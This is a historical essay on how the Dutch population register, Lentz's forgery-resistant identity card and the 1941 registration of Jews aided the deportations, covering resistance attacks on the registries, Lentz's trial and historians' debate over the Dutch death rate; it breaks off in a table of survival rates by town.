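# The Dutch population register, the Holocaust and the warning about state data

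## How the register, the identity card and the registration of Jews were built, up to 1942

Before the Second World War the Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers in Europe. Every municipality kept a continuously updated record of its residents and their addresses. Germany invaded in May 1940. Over the next two years Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who headed the State Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague (the Inspectorate), designed a compulsory identity card that was very hard to forge and ran a separate registration of everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. The occupier classed about 140,000 people as Jews, and roughly three quarters of them did not survive. The case is now often cited as an example of the danger of a state holding a lot of information about its residents. Historians disagree about how much the records contributed to the killing,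 and the answer depends partly on what each record contained, who filled it in and who received a copy.

### The register before the war

A census counts a population every five or ten years and is soon out of date. A register of civil status lists births, marriages and deaths in the order they happen. A population register groups these events by person or family and adds every change of address, so a clerk can look up where someone lives now and where they lived before. Methorst and Lentz (1936) explained these differences in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, published in a German statistical journal. Belgium had kept a population register since 1847, the Netherlands since 1850, Italy since 1871 and Denmark since 1924, while some countries still had none. They wrote that the register was, in theory, "a collection of paper people", each standing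 in for a living person at a central point where the authorities could find out whatever they wanted to know.

Dutch municipal clerks recorded a resident's name, date and place of birth, marital status, occupation, religion, and moves into and out of the municipality. Recording religion was ordinary in a country that organised its schools, newspapers and political parties by denomination.

For decades the clerks kept these entries by household. Lentz's reform instead gave every resident a personal card. The cards had one standard design for the whole country and followed people when they moved to another municipality. Lentz, born in 1894, had started out as an official at the town hall of The Hague. His patron, H. W. Methorst, directed the Central Bureau of Statistics and also headed the Inspectorate until Lentz succeeded him there.

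In his 1938 report, quoted in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), Methorst promised a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of the municipalities and open the way to social research. Seltzer and Anderson reject the common view that population registers are purely administrative and have little connection to statistics, and Methorst's two posts support them. According to *Population Improvement 2.0*, a DataEthics column about Rood's biography *Lentz* (2022), Methorst also had the more ambitious aim of using statistics to plan and "improve" the population, with Lentz's card supplying the data. This idea was respectable in the early twentieth century. None of these purposes involved finding Jews, but the cards were complete, current and individual, and they recorded religion. The reform was finished only shortly before the Germans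 arrived.

### The occupation and the identity card

EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains that Belgium and occupied France came under German military commanders, while the Netherlands got a civil administration dominated by the Nazi Party and the SS. The Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart headed it as Reich Commissioner. Under him, four commissioners-general supervised the Dutch ministries. They included Friedrich Wimmer, who was responsible for administration and justice, and Hanns Rauter, who commanded the SS and the police. The Dutch cabinet had fled to London, leaving orders that the secretaries-general, the top civil servants of the ministries, should stay at their posts and cooperate with the occupier. German officials could therefore issue an order and leave Dutch ministries and about 1,050 municipalities to carry it out. Lentz's superior was Karel Frederiks, secretary-general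 of the Ministry of the Interior.

Until then identity papers had been voluntary in the Netherlands, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. Writers on Lentz often say that the cabinet had rejected a compulsory card shortly before the invasion because it would treat every citizen as a suspect. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, a chronicle entry for 17 October 1940, attributes the new duty to a German command, but Frederiks signed the ordinance of that date. In *Ondergang*, his history of the persecution, the historian and survivor Presser (1965) cites a letter of 21 October in which Frederiks told the Germans that his ministry was already well on the way with identity cards. Presser was willing to believe that the card was in itself an improvement and well meant, but he objected that it tightened the occupier's hold on everyone, most of all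 on the Jews.

Lentz designed the identity card to be hard to forge, and German experts thought it considerably more secure than their own. It had a photograph, a print of the right index finger and a signature. A purple pattern in the background disappeared under a quartz lamp, and the printed text reacted to acetone, so a forger could not easily wash it off. A surviving card from August 1941, the Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection's *Dutch ID Card (Persoonsbewijs) of J. Horsman, Developed by J.L. Lentz* (1941), has three watermarks and its number printed three times along the top.

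The strongest protection, though, lay outside the card. On issuing one, the clerk wrote its serial number and date on the holder's personal card in the population register, and Lentz set up a central registry of identity cards as well. An ordinary policeman who doubted a card could compare its number with the files. The Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* concludes that even an almost perfect forgery could fail this check, and that a fully reliable false identity required a civil servant willing to enter a non-existent person in the administration. (Forgers nonetheless produced cards good enough to save lives.)

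The authorities began issuing identity cards to everyone aged fifteen and over in April 1941, and from 1 January 1942 people had to carry the card at all times. In Amsterdam, non-Jews received their cards first. Jews then had to go to a separate department, and their cards bore a black J. Presser could not establish who first proposed the letter. Lentz wrote on 8 January 1941 that Jews' cards would have a distinguishing mark, and on 15 May he submitted a model to Rauter, who asked for the J to appear twice, in black or red. Frederiks sent all mayors a circular instructing them to stamp it in deep black ink, twice on the card and once on the invitation, which also served as a receipt. The stamp was for people with three or four Jewish grandparents and some with two.

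### The registration of Jews

Officials wanted to register Jews by name before there was an order to do so. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, found that officials in the province of Zeeland had begun compiling lists in June 1940, before anyone had issued instructions, and that in July Fritz Schmidt, another of the commissioners-general, spoke of registering all Jews by name.

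Presser found that the order went through at least nine drafts between the summer and late November 1940. An early one would have required every Jew to fix a placard to the outside of the front door, at its exact centre. Frederiks, who saw the third draft, objected on principle, hoped the Germans would drop the plan, and offered to help with the practical difficulties if they did not. On 6 November one of his department heads asked why municipalities should draw up a separate list of Jews, when special tabs on the cards in the population register would show at first glance who was Jewish. A Dutch ministry that opposed the measure in principle thus proposed the tabs that later made Jewish residents visible in every card tray. The ministry also pressed for written declarations, to spare people the humiliation of reporting in person, and was pleased when the Germans agreed. The Germans also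 preferred written declarations, because they made less work for the offices.

Seyss-Inquart's order, number 6 of 1941, dated 10 January, covered anyone with at least one grandparent who was "fully Jewish by race". A grandparent counted as such if he or she had ever belonged to a Jewish religious community. Presser pointed out the absurdity of using membership of a congregation as a test of race. Frederiks took the definition of a Jew from a German ordinance of October 1940 on Jewish businesses. Three Jewish grandparents made a person a Jew, as did two if the person also belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse. Anyone else with two Jewish grandparents was a "bastard Jew" of the first degree, and anyone with one was a "bastard Jew" of the second degree.

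People had four weeks to register, or ten weeks in Amsterdam, and those who didn't risked five years in prison and the loss of their property. The form required a complete personal description, except for a fingerprint and a portrait. Tammes writes that it closely resembled the French form, except that the French form required details about each parent and grandparent.

Dutch officials then did most of the work of processing the form. The mayor's staff compared it with the declarant's personal card and corrected it where they could. They then marked the personal card J, B I or B II and clipped on a black tab, of a model Lentz had approved, with the same letters in white. The declarant received a yellow certificate for one guilder, half of which went to the population register. The municipality sent its forms to the Inspectorate before the sixteenth of each month.

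*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how the Inspectorate used the forms to build a central card index of Jews in two copies. One copy was for the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, a German office founded in the spring of 1941 under the pretext of emigration, which would select people for deportation. Twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council helped make the cards. The Germans had imposed this council on the Jews of Amsterdam in February 1941 to pass on and carry out their orders, and extended its authority to the whole country that autumn. In June, Lentz's office announced that it would soon begin sorting the data with Hollerith punched cards and asked the Germans whether they had any questions they wanted answered first.

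Neither the Jews nor the municipalities put up much resistance. By 30 April 1941, 1,019 of the 1,050 municipalities had done what the order required. Most of the others had innocent reasons for the delay, and several mayors simply did not read the official gazette. By 5 May, 555 municipalities had sent in forms, 483 had reported that they had no Jews, and twelve had not yet replied. Amsterdam, with some 80,000 Jews, delayed the whole project. In June its mayor warned Rauter that not everyone there had registered, and in August the Germans threatened to send those who still had not registered to a camp. On 21 August, Lentz wrote to municipalities to press them for missing forms (*Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities in Neth*, 1941, Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection).

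Presser looked for Jews who had refused to register and found none, though he assumed there must have been a few. People did not know what was coming. Some were proud and some were afraid. They had also lived all their lives in an orderly country where they were already recorded on all kinds of cards, and refusing one more must have looked pointless. Just after the capitulation, a professor named Posthumus had offered to make the membership records of Amsterdam's Jewish congregation disappear, but his offer was flatly refused.

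The Inspectorate provisionally closed the count on 27 August 1941:

| Mark on the card | Jewish grandparents | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| J | three or four, or two with a Jewish congregation or spouse | 140,552 |
| B I | two | 14,549 |
| B II | one | 5,719 |
| Total | | 160,820 |

Other works give a slightly lower number of "full" Jews. Croes gives 140,001, with the same total of 160,820. The difference of 551 probably comes from later corrections. The August figures were provisional, and the Germans were still ruling on doubtful cases. The Inspectorate was also drawing up new statistics as of 1 October, for which it counted the people who had died since registering. Many of these were men who had died in the Mauthausen concentration camp, where the Germans had sent several hundred young Jews seized in the streets of Amsterdam that February.

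### Lists, maps and changes of address

Because work on the card index was slow, the Security Police, the German force that would run the deportations, demanded lists of Jewish inhabitants directly from the municipalities. It did so in Overijssel, Zeeland and Zuid-Holland in January 1941, Friesland and Noord-Holland in March, Utrecht in June, and Limburg in October. In Gelderland the German currency police asked first, in April. A second round, which Croes takes to be a last check before the removals, ran from February to June 1942. Well before the deportations, the names and addresses of the Jews were on the tabbed municipal cards, in the two copies of the central index, and on these lists.

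The Amsterdam dot map is the best-known product of the registration, but the least useful for making an arrest. The city's statistical office drew it in May 1941, with one dot for every ten Jews, so the Jewish neighbourhoods appear as dark patches. Tammes cites the political scientist James C. Scott for the view that such a map made it easier to round people up. A collector's note in the Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection makes a stronger claim, listing dot maps among the materials for the transport lists and connecting them with a 1942 report by Lentz. But the map doesn't include names or house numbers. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish data on identifiable individuals from figures for very small areas, such as those on the map, which can help to plan an operation on the ground. The map could show a commander which streets to close off, but the Germans needed the card index or a list to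 summon a particular family.

They also needed the right addresses, and the old register kept these up to date. A list of names copied out in 1941 would have been out of date within months. In September 1941, Wimmer told Seyss-Inquart's administration that the central index of Jews was so closely tied to the ordinary population records that changes such as house moves would reach it quickly. The Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* also quotes this passage. Wimmer recommended the index to all branches of the administration, the police and the courts. According to Seltzer and Anderson, Lentz adapted the same system to register the country's Gypsies.

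### One person's data

Judic Lakmaker, née Kijl, was born on 12 November 1897. A museum catalogue entry, *Persoonsbewijs*, describes her surviving identity card, which was issued in Amsterdam on 27 August 1941 and has her photograph, her fingerprints and a stamped J. The rest of this account is reconstructed from the rules that applied to any Jewish woman in the city.

Before the war, Amsterdam's clerks kept a personal card recording her birth date, marriage to Karel Lakmaker, address and religion. Early in 1941 she had ten weeks to fill in the declaration. A clerk laid it next to her personal card, wrote a J on the card and attached the tab. The declaration went to The Hague, where typists turned it into two index cards, one of them for the Zentralstelle. In August she collected her identity card, and a clerk copied its number onto her personal card. If she had bought a false identity card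 to replace it, a policeman with access to the files could have discovered that the new number belonged to nobody, or to someone else. If she had moved, the municipality would have had to report it.

In July 1942 the Germans began sending out individually addressed orders to report for transport to Westerbork, the transit camp in the north-east from which most of the deportation trains left. For someone in her position, the Zentralstelle had the name, current address and classification as a Jew that a summons required. About half of those who received a summons ignored it, according to EHRI, and by September police were going from house to house to fetch people in the evenings, when Jews had to be at home.

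### What the old entry supplied, and what the declaration added

The old religion entry would have been enough to find a large share of the Jews in the Netherlands, because most belonged, at least nominally, to a congregation. The lists from Zeeland in June 1940 can only have come from that entry or from local knowledge, since nobody had yet declared anything.

The entry in the pre-war register did not show descent. Presser describes a ship's carpenter of 62 with four Jewish grandparents, baptised, married to a non-Jew and the father of seven baptised children, who wrote desperate letters to the German authorities about the J on his card. He also mentions a fanatical member of the Dutch Nazi party who was of Jewish descent and had never told her husband. The pre-war register would ordinarily have listed people like these as Christians or as having no religion. The Germans knew of them because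 they had declared themselves in the 1941 registration, which also gathered cards scattered across a thousand municipalities into one index and assigned each person in it a legal category.

It is much harder to say whether the register was used to catch people who had not declared themselves. Mayors had to check each declaration form against the personal card, but this covered only people who had sent in a form. Early in 1942 Lentz warned the Germans that the general card index contained people with names such as Kohn and Levy who had not registered. The Germans considered demanding proof of descent from them, but Presser could not find out whether they did. A German document of 3 July 1942 records that the Inspectorate was willing to search the registers again by religion, by the sound of the name and by family ties. Lentz evidently believed that the old data could identify people who had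 not registered, but no result of the search is known. Wimmer was surprised at how few half- and quarter-Jews had come forward, and attributed this to a low rate of intermarriage. Some of them may instead have kept quiet, and with a non-Jewish name and no congregation they would have been the hardest to find. Much of the evidence that could settle the matter no longer exists, because after the liberation the Dutch government had the declaration forms destroyed and called in the cards marked with a J to be destroyed as well.

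Lentz saw no cause for regret in 1942. On 7 October, in the third month of the deportations, he thanked the Germans for their favourable opinion of his office and cited its motto, that keeping the population records is a form of service. That autumn he also defended his work to a group of prominent Dutchmen whom the Germans were holding hostage. By his own later account, he told them that the register had not caused the German measures and that without it the Germans would have enforced them by searching house after house and driving people out with bayonets. Rood considers this account a falsification of what took place.

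## Attempts to destroy the records, and the judgment on Lentz, 1942 to 1947

By Lentz's account, when he began his talk to the hostages in the autumn of 1942, people in the hall shouted that it would be better to blow up all the population registers. He answered that he had not come to listen to such stupid remarks. Rood distrusts this account, but the idea was serious by then. Late that year a resistance group attacked the registry in Wageningen. In March 1943 another group, made up of forgers who had found that good forgeries were not enough, tried to burn the registry in Amsterdam.

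### False cards and false entries

The first of two checks a false identity card had to pass was a policeman's inspection of the photograph, stamps and paper, and forgers became good at passing it. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who had fled to the Netherlands in 1936, filled in blank cards, and swapped photographs and altered details on existing ones. The National Holocaust Museum credits her with saving hundreds of people. In July 1942 the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen, the artist and writer Willem Arondeus and others founded the Identity Card Centre (Persoonsbewijzencentrale). It had printed about 80,000 false cards by the end of the war, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*.

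The second check was a search for the card's number in the files, where the quality of the forgery made no difference. Even a genuine card with a new photograph failed, because the files described its first owner. Stolen blank cards were the best to use, but only until the police discovered the theft and noted the numbers. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Fatsoenlijk land*, resistance groups in Amsterdam late in the war kept a catalogue of identity cards and ration coupons that had become too dangerous to use.

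A false identity could pass the second check if the invented person was added to the register. Jan Hemelrijk arranged this in Amsterdam in the last winter of the war. He ran the documents office of the VGA, a federation of resistance groups that mainly hid Jews. The Identity Card Centre supplied him with forged personal cards, which the director of the Amsterdam registry exchanged for genuine ones. Hemelrijk's staff typed an invented name and past on each card. The cards then went into the trays among the real ones, so a policeman who looked the person up would find that everything matched. Couriers visited people in hiding to collect the fingerprints for their identity cards.

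This work was slow and required help from a friendly official. Hemelrijk's first blank identity card came from a clerk in Amstelveen, just outside the city, and the stamp of The Hague came from a contact in a rationing office. At the end of January 1945, after the deportations from Westerbork had ended, his office had so many unfinished requests that it stopped accepting new ones.

### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

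Destroying the register was a cruder way to prevent false identity cards from being checked against it. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* gives this as the attackers' reason. The files, which included more than 70,000 Amsterdam Jews, were also used to find men for forced labour in Germany and to trace members of the resistance.

Arondeus and Van der Veen planned the attack with artists, students and friends, among them the designer Willem Sandberg and the cellist Frieda Belinfante. They agreed that nobody should be killed. The registry occupied a former concert hall next to the Artis zoo, and after Wageningen it was under guard. Some members of the group had stolen explosives from the fortress at Naarden in 1940. A tailor among them made police uniforms. They also told sympathetic men in the fire brigade about the attack in advance.

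On the evening of Saturday 27 March 1943, nine men went to the building, six in uniform and three in ordinary clothes. Arondeus, dressed as a police captain, told the guard at the door that they had come to search for suspicious people, then went in and called the other guards together. His men disarmed the guards, medical students injected them with a sedative, and the group carried them out in the dark to the grounds of the zoo. Then they pulled open the filing cabinets, threw the papers in heaps, poured benzene over them and set the charges. The explosions came at about eleven o'clock. The firemen deliberately took their time getting there, then used far more water than the fire required to spoil what had not burned.

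The Germans caught the group within days. Their security service offered a reward, and Pieter Teunissen, a member of the Dutch Nazi party, reported names that a colleague had let slip at work. Teunissen received 6,500 guilders. The names led to Joop Hoogsteder, a friend of Arondeus who knew who had taken part. The Germans arrested Hoogsteder on 1 April and broke him under interrogation, and 21 arrests followed, according to TracesOfWar. Other accounts attribute the arrests to a notebook with names that the Germans found in Arondeus's home.

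An SS and police court condemned twelve men to death, and a firing squad shot them in the dunes near Overveen. The youngest, Guus Reitsma, was 20, and the oldest, Cornelis Barentsen, was 50. Arondeus was openly gay, and before his execution he asked that people be told that homosexuals were not cowards. Two other men and a woman went to prison. Van der Veen escaped, but the Germans caught him after a raid on an Amsterdam prison and shot him in June 1944. Sandberg survived.

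Sources differ on the date of the executions, but 1 July 1943 is better supported than 2 July. The Anne Frank House gives 2 July. TracesOfWar reports that the court announced the sentences on 1 July and carried them out the same day. The plaque Sandberg designed at the building also has 1 July under the twelve names, according to a transcription in the Historical Marker Database's *Vernieling Bevolkingsregister / The Attack on the Population Register*.

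### What burned

The Anne Frank House and TracesOfWar both put the damage at 15 percent of the records. Another figure in circulation, 800,000 identity cards, can't be right as it stands, because people carried their identity cards with them and the registry kept files about them. It can't mean 800,000 current personal cards either. Amsterdam had about 800,000 inhabitants, so the fire would have had to destroy every inhabitant's card, and the clerks could not have kept using the same register afterwards.

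Until 1939 Amsterdam's clerks kept the register on family cards, filed under the head of the household. They then changed to one card per person. The archive inspector van den Belt reports in *Overbrenging Amsterdamse woningkaarten 1954-1989* that the original family cards for 1893 to 1939 were destroyed in the attack, apart from 28 that turned up in 2011. The city had filmed the family cards in 1939, so their contents survived. The personal cards in use at the time of the attack belong to a series that the registry continued until 1994 and handed over to the archive in 2009. A separate set of cards, arranged by street and house number, also survived.

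Part of what the fire destroyed was an outdated file that also existed on film. The figure of 800,000 may include these old cards, or it may be the size of the whole register, mistakenly repeated as the size of the loss. A better figure for the loss is 15 percent, plus a few thousand documents that water made unreadable. Many of the current cards survived because they were packed tightly in their drawers, where fire hardly reached them, and because nine men in a hurry could not empty every cabinet.

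### What the attack achieved

When the attack took place on 27 March 1943, the deportation trains had been running for more than eight months. Bakker (2020), in *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust*, puts the total number of Jews deported from the Netherlands at 107,000. Croes, summarising the historians Griffioen and Zeller, writes that by about May 1943 most of those who would die had already been killed. Roughly half of the deportees had therefore probably been deported before the attack.

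The attack also missed the files that the Germans used for the deportations. According to De Jong, who wrote the standard history of the Netherlands in the war, the Zentralstelle's staff began around 1 July 1942 to take cards out of their own index of Jews and list the first people to be deported. Typists of the Jewish Council copied the names and addresses onto the summonses. After someone had left, the staff put the card back marked with an A, presumably for *Abtransportiert* ("transported away"). The Zentralstelle worked from a former girls' school in another part of the city. The declarations of 1941 and the central registry of identity cards were in The Hague, and the Security Police had the municipal lists. The fire may have held up the changes of address that passed from the register to the index of Jews, but people who went into hiding did not report their moves anyway.

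The attack could still help people living on forged papers. The Anne Frank House writes that the registry was unusable for a long time, and that clerks in touch with the resistance were able to insert false information in the confusion. The claim that the attack saved lives rests on this, and it is plausible. For some months a policeman in Amsterdam would often have been unable to disprove a forged card, and a false entry made in that period would have kept protecting its holder after the files were back in order. But neither the Anne Frank House nor TracesOfWar estimates how many people were saved. The claim also concerns only people who already had a hiding place or a false name, because the Zentralstelle could use its own index to find families still living at their registered addresses.

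### The air raid on Kleykamp

Lentz's Inspectorate still kept duplicates of the identity card data at Kleykamp, a villa in The Hague. As long as these existed, officials could check a card from any municipality against them and detect a forgery. The resistance asked London to destroy the duplicates, and British bombers attacked the villa on 11 April 1944.

The raid took place on a working day, when the filing cabinets would be open. This avoided the problem of closed drawers not burning, which had defeated the Amsterdam group, but it meant bombing the building while the clerks were at their desks. Sixty-two people died and 23 were badly wounded, according to Bakker. On the raid's 75th anniversary, TracesOfWar's *Gerelateerd nieuws aan Monument Bombardement Kleykamp* reported that the amateur historian Henk Kuilder had concluded, after three years of research, that the Dutch government in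 exile had deliberately killed Dutch officials who were working for the Germans. The timing supports him to the extent that whoever chose a working day knew there would be people inside, but it does not show that killing them was the aim.

Bakker writes that the raid burned only part of the archive, without estimating how much, and came too late for the Jews already deported. The Jews it could still protect were those in hiding. Croes cites an estimate by the historian Bob Moore that 25,000 Jews went into hiding during the occupation and that the Germans and their helpers caught about 10,000 of them. The raid could also help a much larger group, the 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men who hid from mid-1943 onwards to avoid forced labour in Germany. But even destroying the whole archive at Kleykamp would not have removed every record of the identity cards, because each card's number was also on the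 holder's personal card at the town hall.

### The government destroys the rest

The most thorough destruction of the records came after the war. The declaration forms were destroyed first, and at the end of April 1946 the new Dutch government called in the personal cards marked with a J. Croes infers that the government did not want incriminating material in the archives. Because it removed these cards, gaps in Amsterdam's surviving series of personal cards do not show what the 1943 fire destroyed.

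Town halls had kept copies of many of the lists that the municipalities made for the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and these copies outlasted the order to destroy the originals. Croes and Tammes later relied on them to match 126,619 names from 306 municipalities with a memorial book of the dead and work out who had survived. Copies had also frustrated the resistance's attempts to destroy records.

### Lentz's fall and trial

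By then Lentz had lost his career and his family. His wife and daughter had turned against him and his work during the occupation. When the resistance became interested in him as head of the registers, he went into hiding, stopped working and eventually begged to be dismissed. In spring 1945, while on long-term sick leave and waiting for the German defeat, he wrote the memoir that contains the story of the hostages. Shortly after the liberation, the authorities arrested him on suspicion of collaboration.

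In 1946 a commission purging the civil service found that no policeman, informer or provocateur had done the Dutch cause such immeasurable damage as Lentz, the creator of the identity card. He was dishonourably dismissed as a result. In 1947 a special court for collaborators convicted him, but not for his part in the identity card, and sentenced him to three years in prison, most of which he had already spent in custody. He withdrew from public life and died in 1963, almost unnoticed.

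Lentz argued in his defence, as he said he had told the hostages, that without the register the same measures would have been carried out with more violence. He gave the example of forced labour, arguing that the register had allowed an organised departure with a system of warnings. His defence is partly true, because the decision to deport the Jews came from Berlin and the Germans also deported Jews from countries with poorer records.

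But the events of July 1942, before Lentz spoke that autumn, are evidence against the claim that paper took the place of violence. The Zentralstelle posted its first thousand summonses on 4 July, and many people ignored them. It had Amsterdam policemen deliver the next ones by hand, but many people still stayed away. On 14 July German police closed off streets in the city and seized more than 500 Jewish men and women. The Germans threatened to send them to a concentration camp unless the 4,000 people selected for deportation came forward. Messengers of the Jewish Council delivered this threat to the homes of the 4,000 the same day. The card index had made the violence more effective, because the Germans could seize hundreds of people at random and use them to put pressure on thousands whom they knew by name.

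Lentz's superior, Frederiks, also thought the register could do harm. In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use it to call up men for work in Germany, as in Lentz's example. According to Bakker, Frederiks forbade this and threatened to resign, at some risk to himself. Bakker adds that no registry official had protested against the earlier registration of the Jews.

### Obedient or willing?

Few people had heard of Lentz until 1974, when De Jong wrote some pages about him in the fifth volume of his history and adapted the commission's sentence about immeasurable damage. De Jong portrayed him as a *dienstklopper*, a stickler for duty, and as an unworldly perfectionist who carried out every order with great devotion. He wrote that Lentz was neither a Nazi nor a member of the Dutch Nazi party. Later writers adopted this portrait, and some of them cited Lentz as an example of "the banality of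 evil", the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for great wrongs done by people who do not think about what they are doing.

Rood agrees that Lentz was not a Nazi but rejects the rest, and calls the picture of him as a mindless cog a kind of reassurance. He asks why, if Lentz was so compliant, he never listened to his own wife and daughter. He also argues that Lentz was ambitious and that the war gave him his chance, since his work under the occupation continued what he had been doing for years. Rood finds that Lentz falsified the scene with the hostages in the memoir, which suggests that he knew his conduct needed defending. Rood concludes that Lentz was a perfect and willing instrument who made free and rational choices, and that both the judges and later historians misjudged him because they lacked information.

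Some of Rood's evidence is weaker than it looks. Lentz could have ignored his family simply because he was absorbed in his work, which is close to what De Jong believed, and his dishonest 1945 memoir is better evidence of his feelings at the end of the war than of his intentions in 1941. The stronger evidence for Rood's view is in the German correspondence that Presser had already used. It shows that Lentz volunteered his services, with the punched cards and with his warning about people who had not registered, when an official who merely obeyed would have waited for an order. His motive is harder to establish. It may have been pride in a complete register, and Rood himself argues that such a deliberate choice need not come from antisemitism.

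## Why three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed

Historians have tried to work out how many deaths Lentz's records caused, first by comparing the Netherlands with its neighbours and later by comparing Dutch towns with each other.

### The figures

Sources put the death rate at 73, 74 or 75 percent, depending on how they count and round. The Germans deported 107,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, and roughly 5,000 came back. That leaves 102,000 dead, or 73 percent. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, count 104,000 dead, or 74 percent, because they include Jews who killed themselves or who died in Dutch camps and prisons, in hiding, or while trying to reach Switzerland or Spain. Blom (2005), in *A Dutch Historian Explains Why Jews Fared Worse in the Netherlands*, uses the lower number of dead and rounds the percentage up to "nearly 75 per cent".

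Belgium and France had much lower rates. Most of the figures below come from the comparison that Griffioen and Zeller wrote for EHRI.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Dead | 104,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Death rate | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Occupation | civil, under the Nazi Party and the SS | military | military in the north, with a French government at Vichy |
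| German police | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| Share seized by the local regular police | 24% | 17% | 61% |
| Organised hiding spreads | from May 1943 | from autumn 1942 | from autumn 1942 |

The police shares for the Netherlands and Belgium are percentages of the people deported. The French share is a percentage of the dead, including people who died in French internment camps. Older works usually give the Belgian death rate as 40 percent.

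The gap comes from how many Jews the Germans managed to deport from each country, not from conditions in the camps. Blom (1987) calculated that only 1 to 5 percent of the Jews deported from each western country survived, except for those from Denmark.

### Dutch collaboration and Dutch efficiency

The earliest explanations concerned the Germans and the country's geography. Léon Poliakov argued in 1951 that the SS had more influence in the Netherlands than in Belgium and pushed the persecution forward faster (Griffioen and Zeller, 1998, *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas*). Ten years later Raul Hilberg described the country as a trap. It was crowded, it had no mountains or large forests, and in May 1940 the only way out was by sea.

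In his 1965 history, Presser turned attention to the Dutch themselves, accusing the Dutch authorities of tolerating the persecution and the leaders of the Jewish Council of collaborating in it. According to The Low Countries' *The Holocaust in Dutch Historiography*, the book sold 150,000 copies in eight months, and reviewers wrote of guilt and shame. The historian Ivo Schöffer, however, found it one-sided, and critics objected that Presser wrote only from the victims' point of view, which obscured how systematically the Germans had worked. De Haan (2010), in *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*, adds that Presser suggested a link between the course of the persecution and extensive Dutch collaboration but did not substantiate it, which would have required a comparison with other occupied countries.

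Blom made the comparison in a 1987 article, which appeared in English in 1989. He was struck that the Netherlands had little open antisemitism but the highest Jewish death rate in western Europe, a contrast two sociologists later named "the Dutch paradox". He partly attributed it to the quality of the Dutch bureaucracy. Belgian and French officials had some tradition of dodging orders from above, while Dutch officials carried them out thoroughly. Blom's best examples were the nearly perfect population register and the identity card.

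Croes reads Blom as making this efficiency the decisive factor, but Blom himself spreads the weight more evenly across three causes: a united and capable occupation regime with strong SS influence, a population and bureaucracy that cooperated, and a Jewish population so well integrated that it reacted as cooperatively as everyone else. The register belongs to the second cause. Blom also called his argument impressionistic and closer to hypotheses than to conclusions.

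In *Victims and Survivors* (1997), Bob Moore kept most of this list. In Croes's summary, Moore considered population registration the main way Dutch officials helped the Germans, but he also asked why most Jews never tried to hide. Some had parents or children to look after. Others lacked money or could not find a hiding place, and Moore thought that most Jews shared the general Dutch deference to authority.

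### German police, deception and time

Griffioen and Zeller give most weight to the German police. In March 1942 Rauter told Frederiks that the Dutch civil service no longer had any say over Jews, and from then on his police could plan the deportations almost alone. In Belgium the German police had to take account of a military administration that wanted calm. In France they depended on the Vichy government, whose police made the large arrests of July and August 1942, using lists of names and addresses in Paris. Vichy stopped these arrests in September, after protests from the churches and pressure from the United States. The Germans had thirty trains ready for October but could not fill them.

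The German police in the Netherlands could use deception because they were free from interference. From early 1942 they had Jewish men sent to labour camps inside the country, and many of these men believed the work would save them from being sent to Poland. In October the police emptied the camps and rounded up the men's families, more than 12,000 people in all. They left hospitals, orphanages and old people's homes alone until January 1943, then emptied those too. These operations accounted for about a fifth of all deportees.

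Temporary exemptions had a similar effect. By December 1942 about 46,000 Jews held one, often through the Jewish Council, and the Germans then withdrew them group by group. Holders had a reason to keep living at their registered addresses, where the police could come in the evening. Griffioen and Zeller don't treat the register as a separate cause, but in their account it probably did most harm by letting the police find people whom deception had kept at home.

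In Belgium the Germans used open violence in August and September 1942, which warned everyone they did not catch. The remaining Jews took off their stars, sold their furniture and looked for false papers. More than 90 percent of them were immigrants or refugees, and many had fled persecution before. They also found help sooner than Jews in the Netherlands. The Germans began conscripting Belgians for work in Germany in October 1942, which drove many non-Jews underground and created networks that Jews could use. Comparable Dutch networks grew only after the strikes of April and May 1943, about eight months later. Between March and July 1943 the Germans sent more than 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to the extermination camp at Sobibor, of whom 18 survived.

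Griffioen and Zeller also estimate what the Dutch police contributed. Dutch regular policemen arrested about 26,000 Jews, or 19 percent of the country's Jewish population, while Belgian policemen helped to seize 4,300, or 7 percent of Belgium's. The difference of 12 points is about a third of the 35-point gap between the Dutch death rate of 75 percent and the Belgian rate of 40 percent. This estimate holds only if nobody else would have caught the people whom the Dutch police arrested, which is doubtful in a country with 4,700 German policemen. France is another reason to treat the estimate with caution, because local police made the largest share of arrests there but the death rate was the lowest of the three countries.

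Bakker argues instead that Dutch authorities gave the Germans more help, and rejects the view that the Germans took more freedom in the Netherlands. He cites Willy Lages, the head of the Zentralstelle, who said after the war that without the Dutch police the Germans would not have reached even 10 percent of their targets. Lages was a war criminal and had strong reason to shift some of the blame to the Dutch. Bakker has better evidence from Enschede and Hengelo, in the east, where he writes that officials refused to cooperate and more Jews survived.

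### Survival by town

Nobody had measured such local differences across the whole country until the 2000s, when Croes and Tammes matched the municipal lists with *In Memoriam*, the memorial book of those who died. A computer compared each listed person's date of birth and the first two letters of their first name and surname with the entries in the book, and anyone it did not find there was counted as a survivor. A single wrong digit in a birth date could therefore cause a victim to be counted as a survivor, which is probably why their survival rate, 29.6 percent, is 2.5 points higher than the accepted national figure.

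An error of that size can't account for the differences they found among the 306 municipalities:

| Municipality | Jews, October 1941 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6% |
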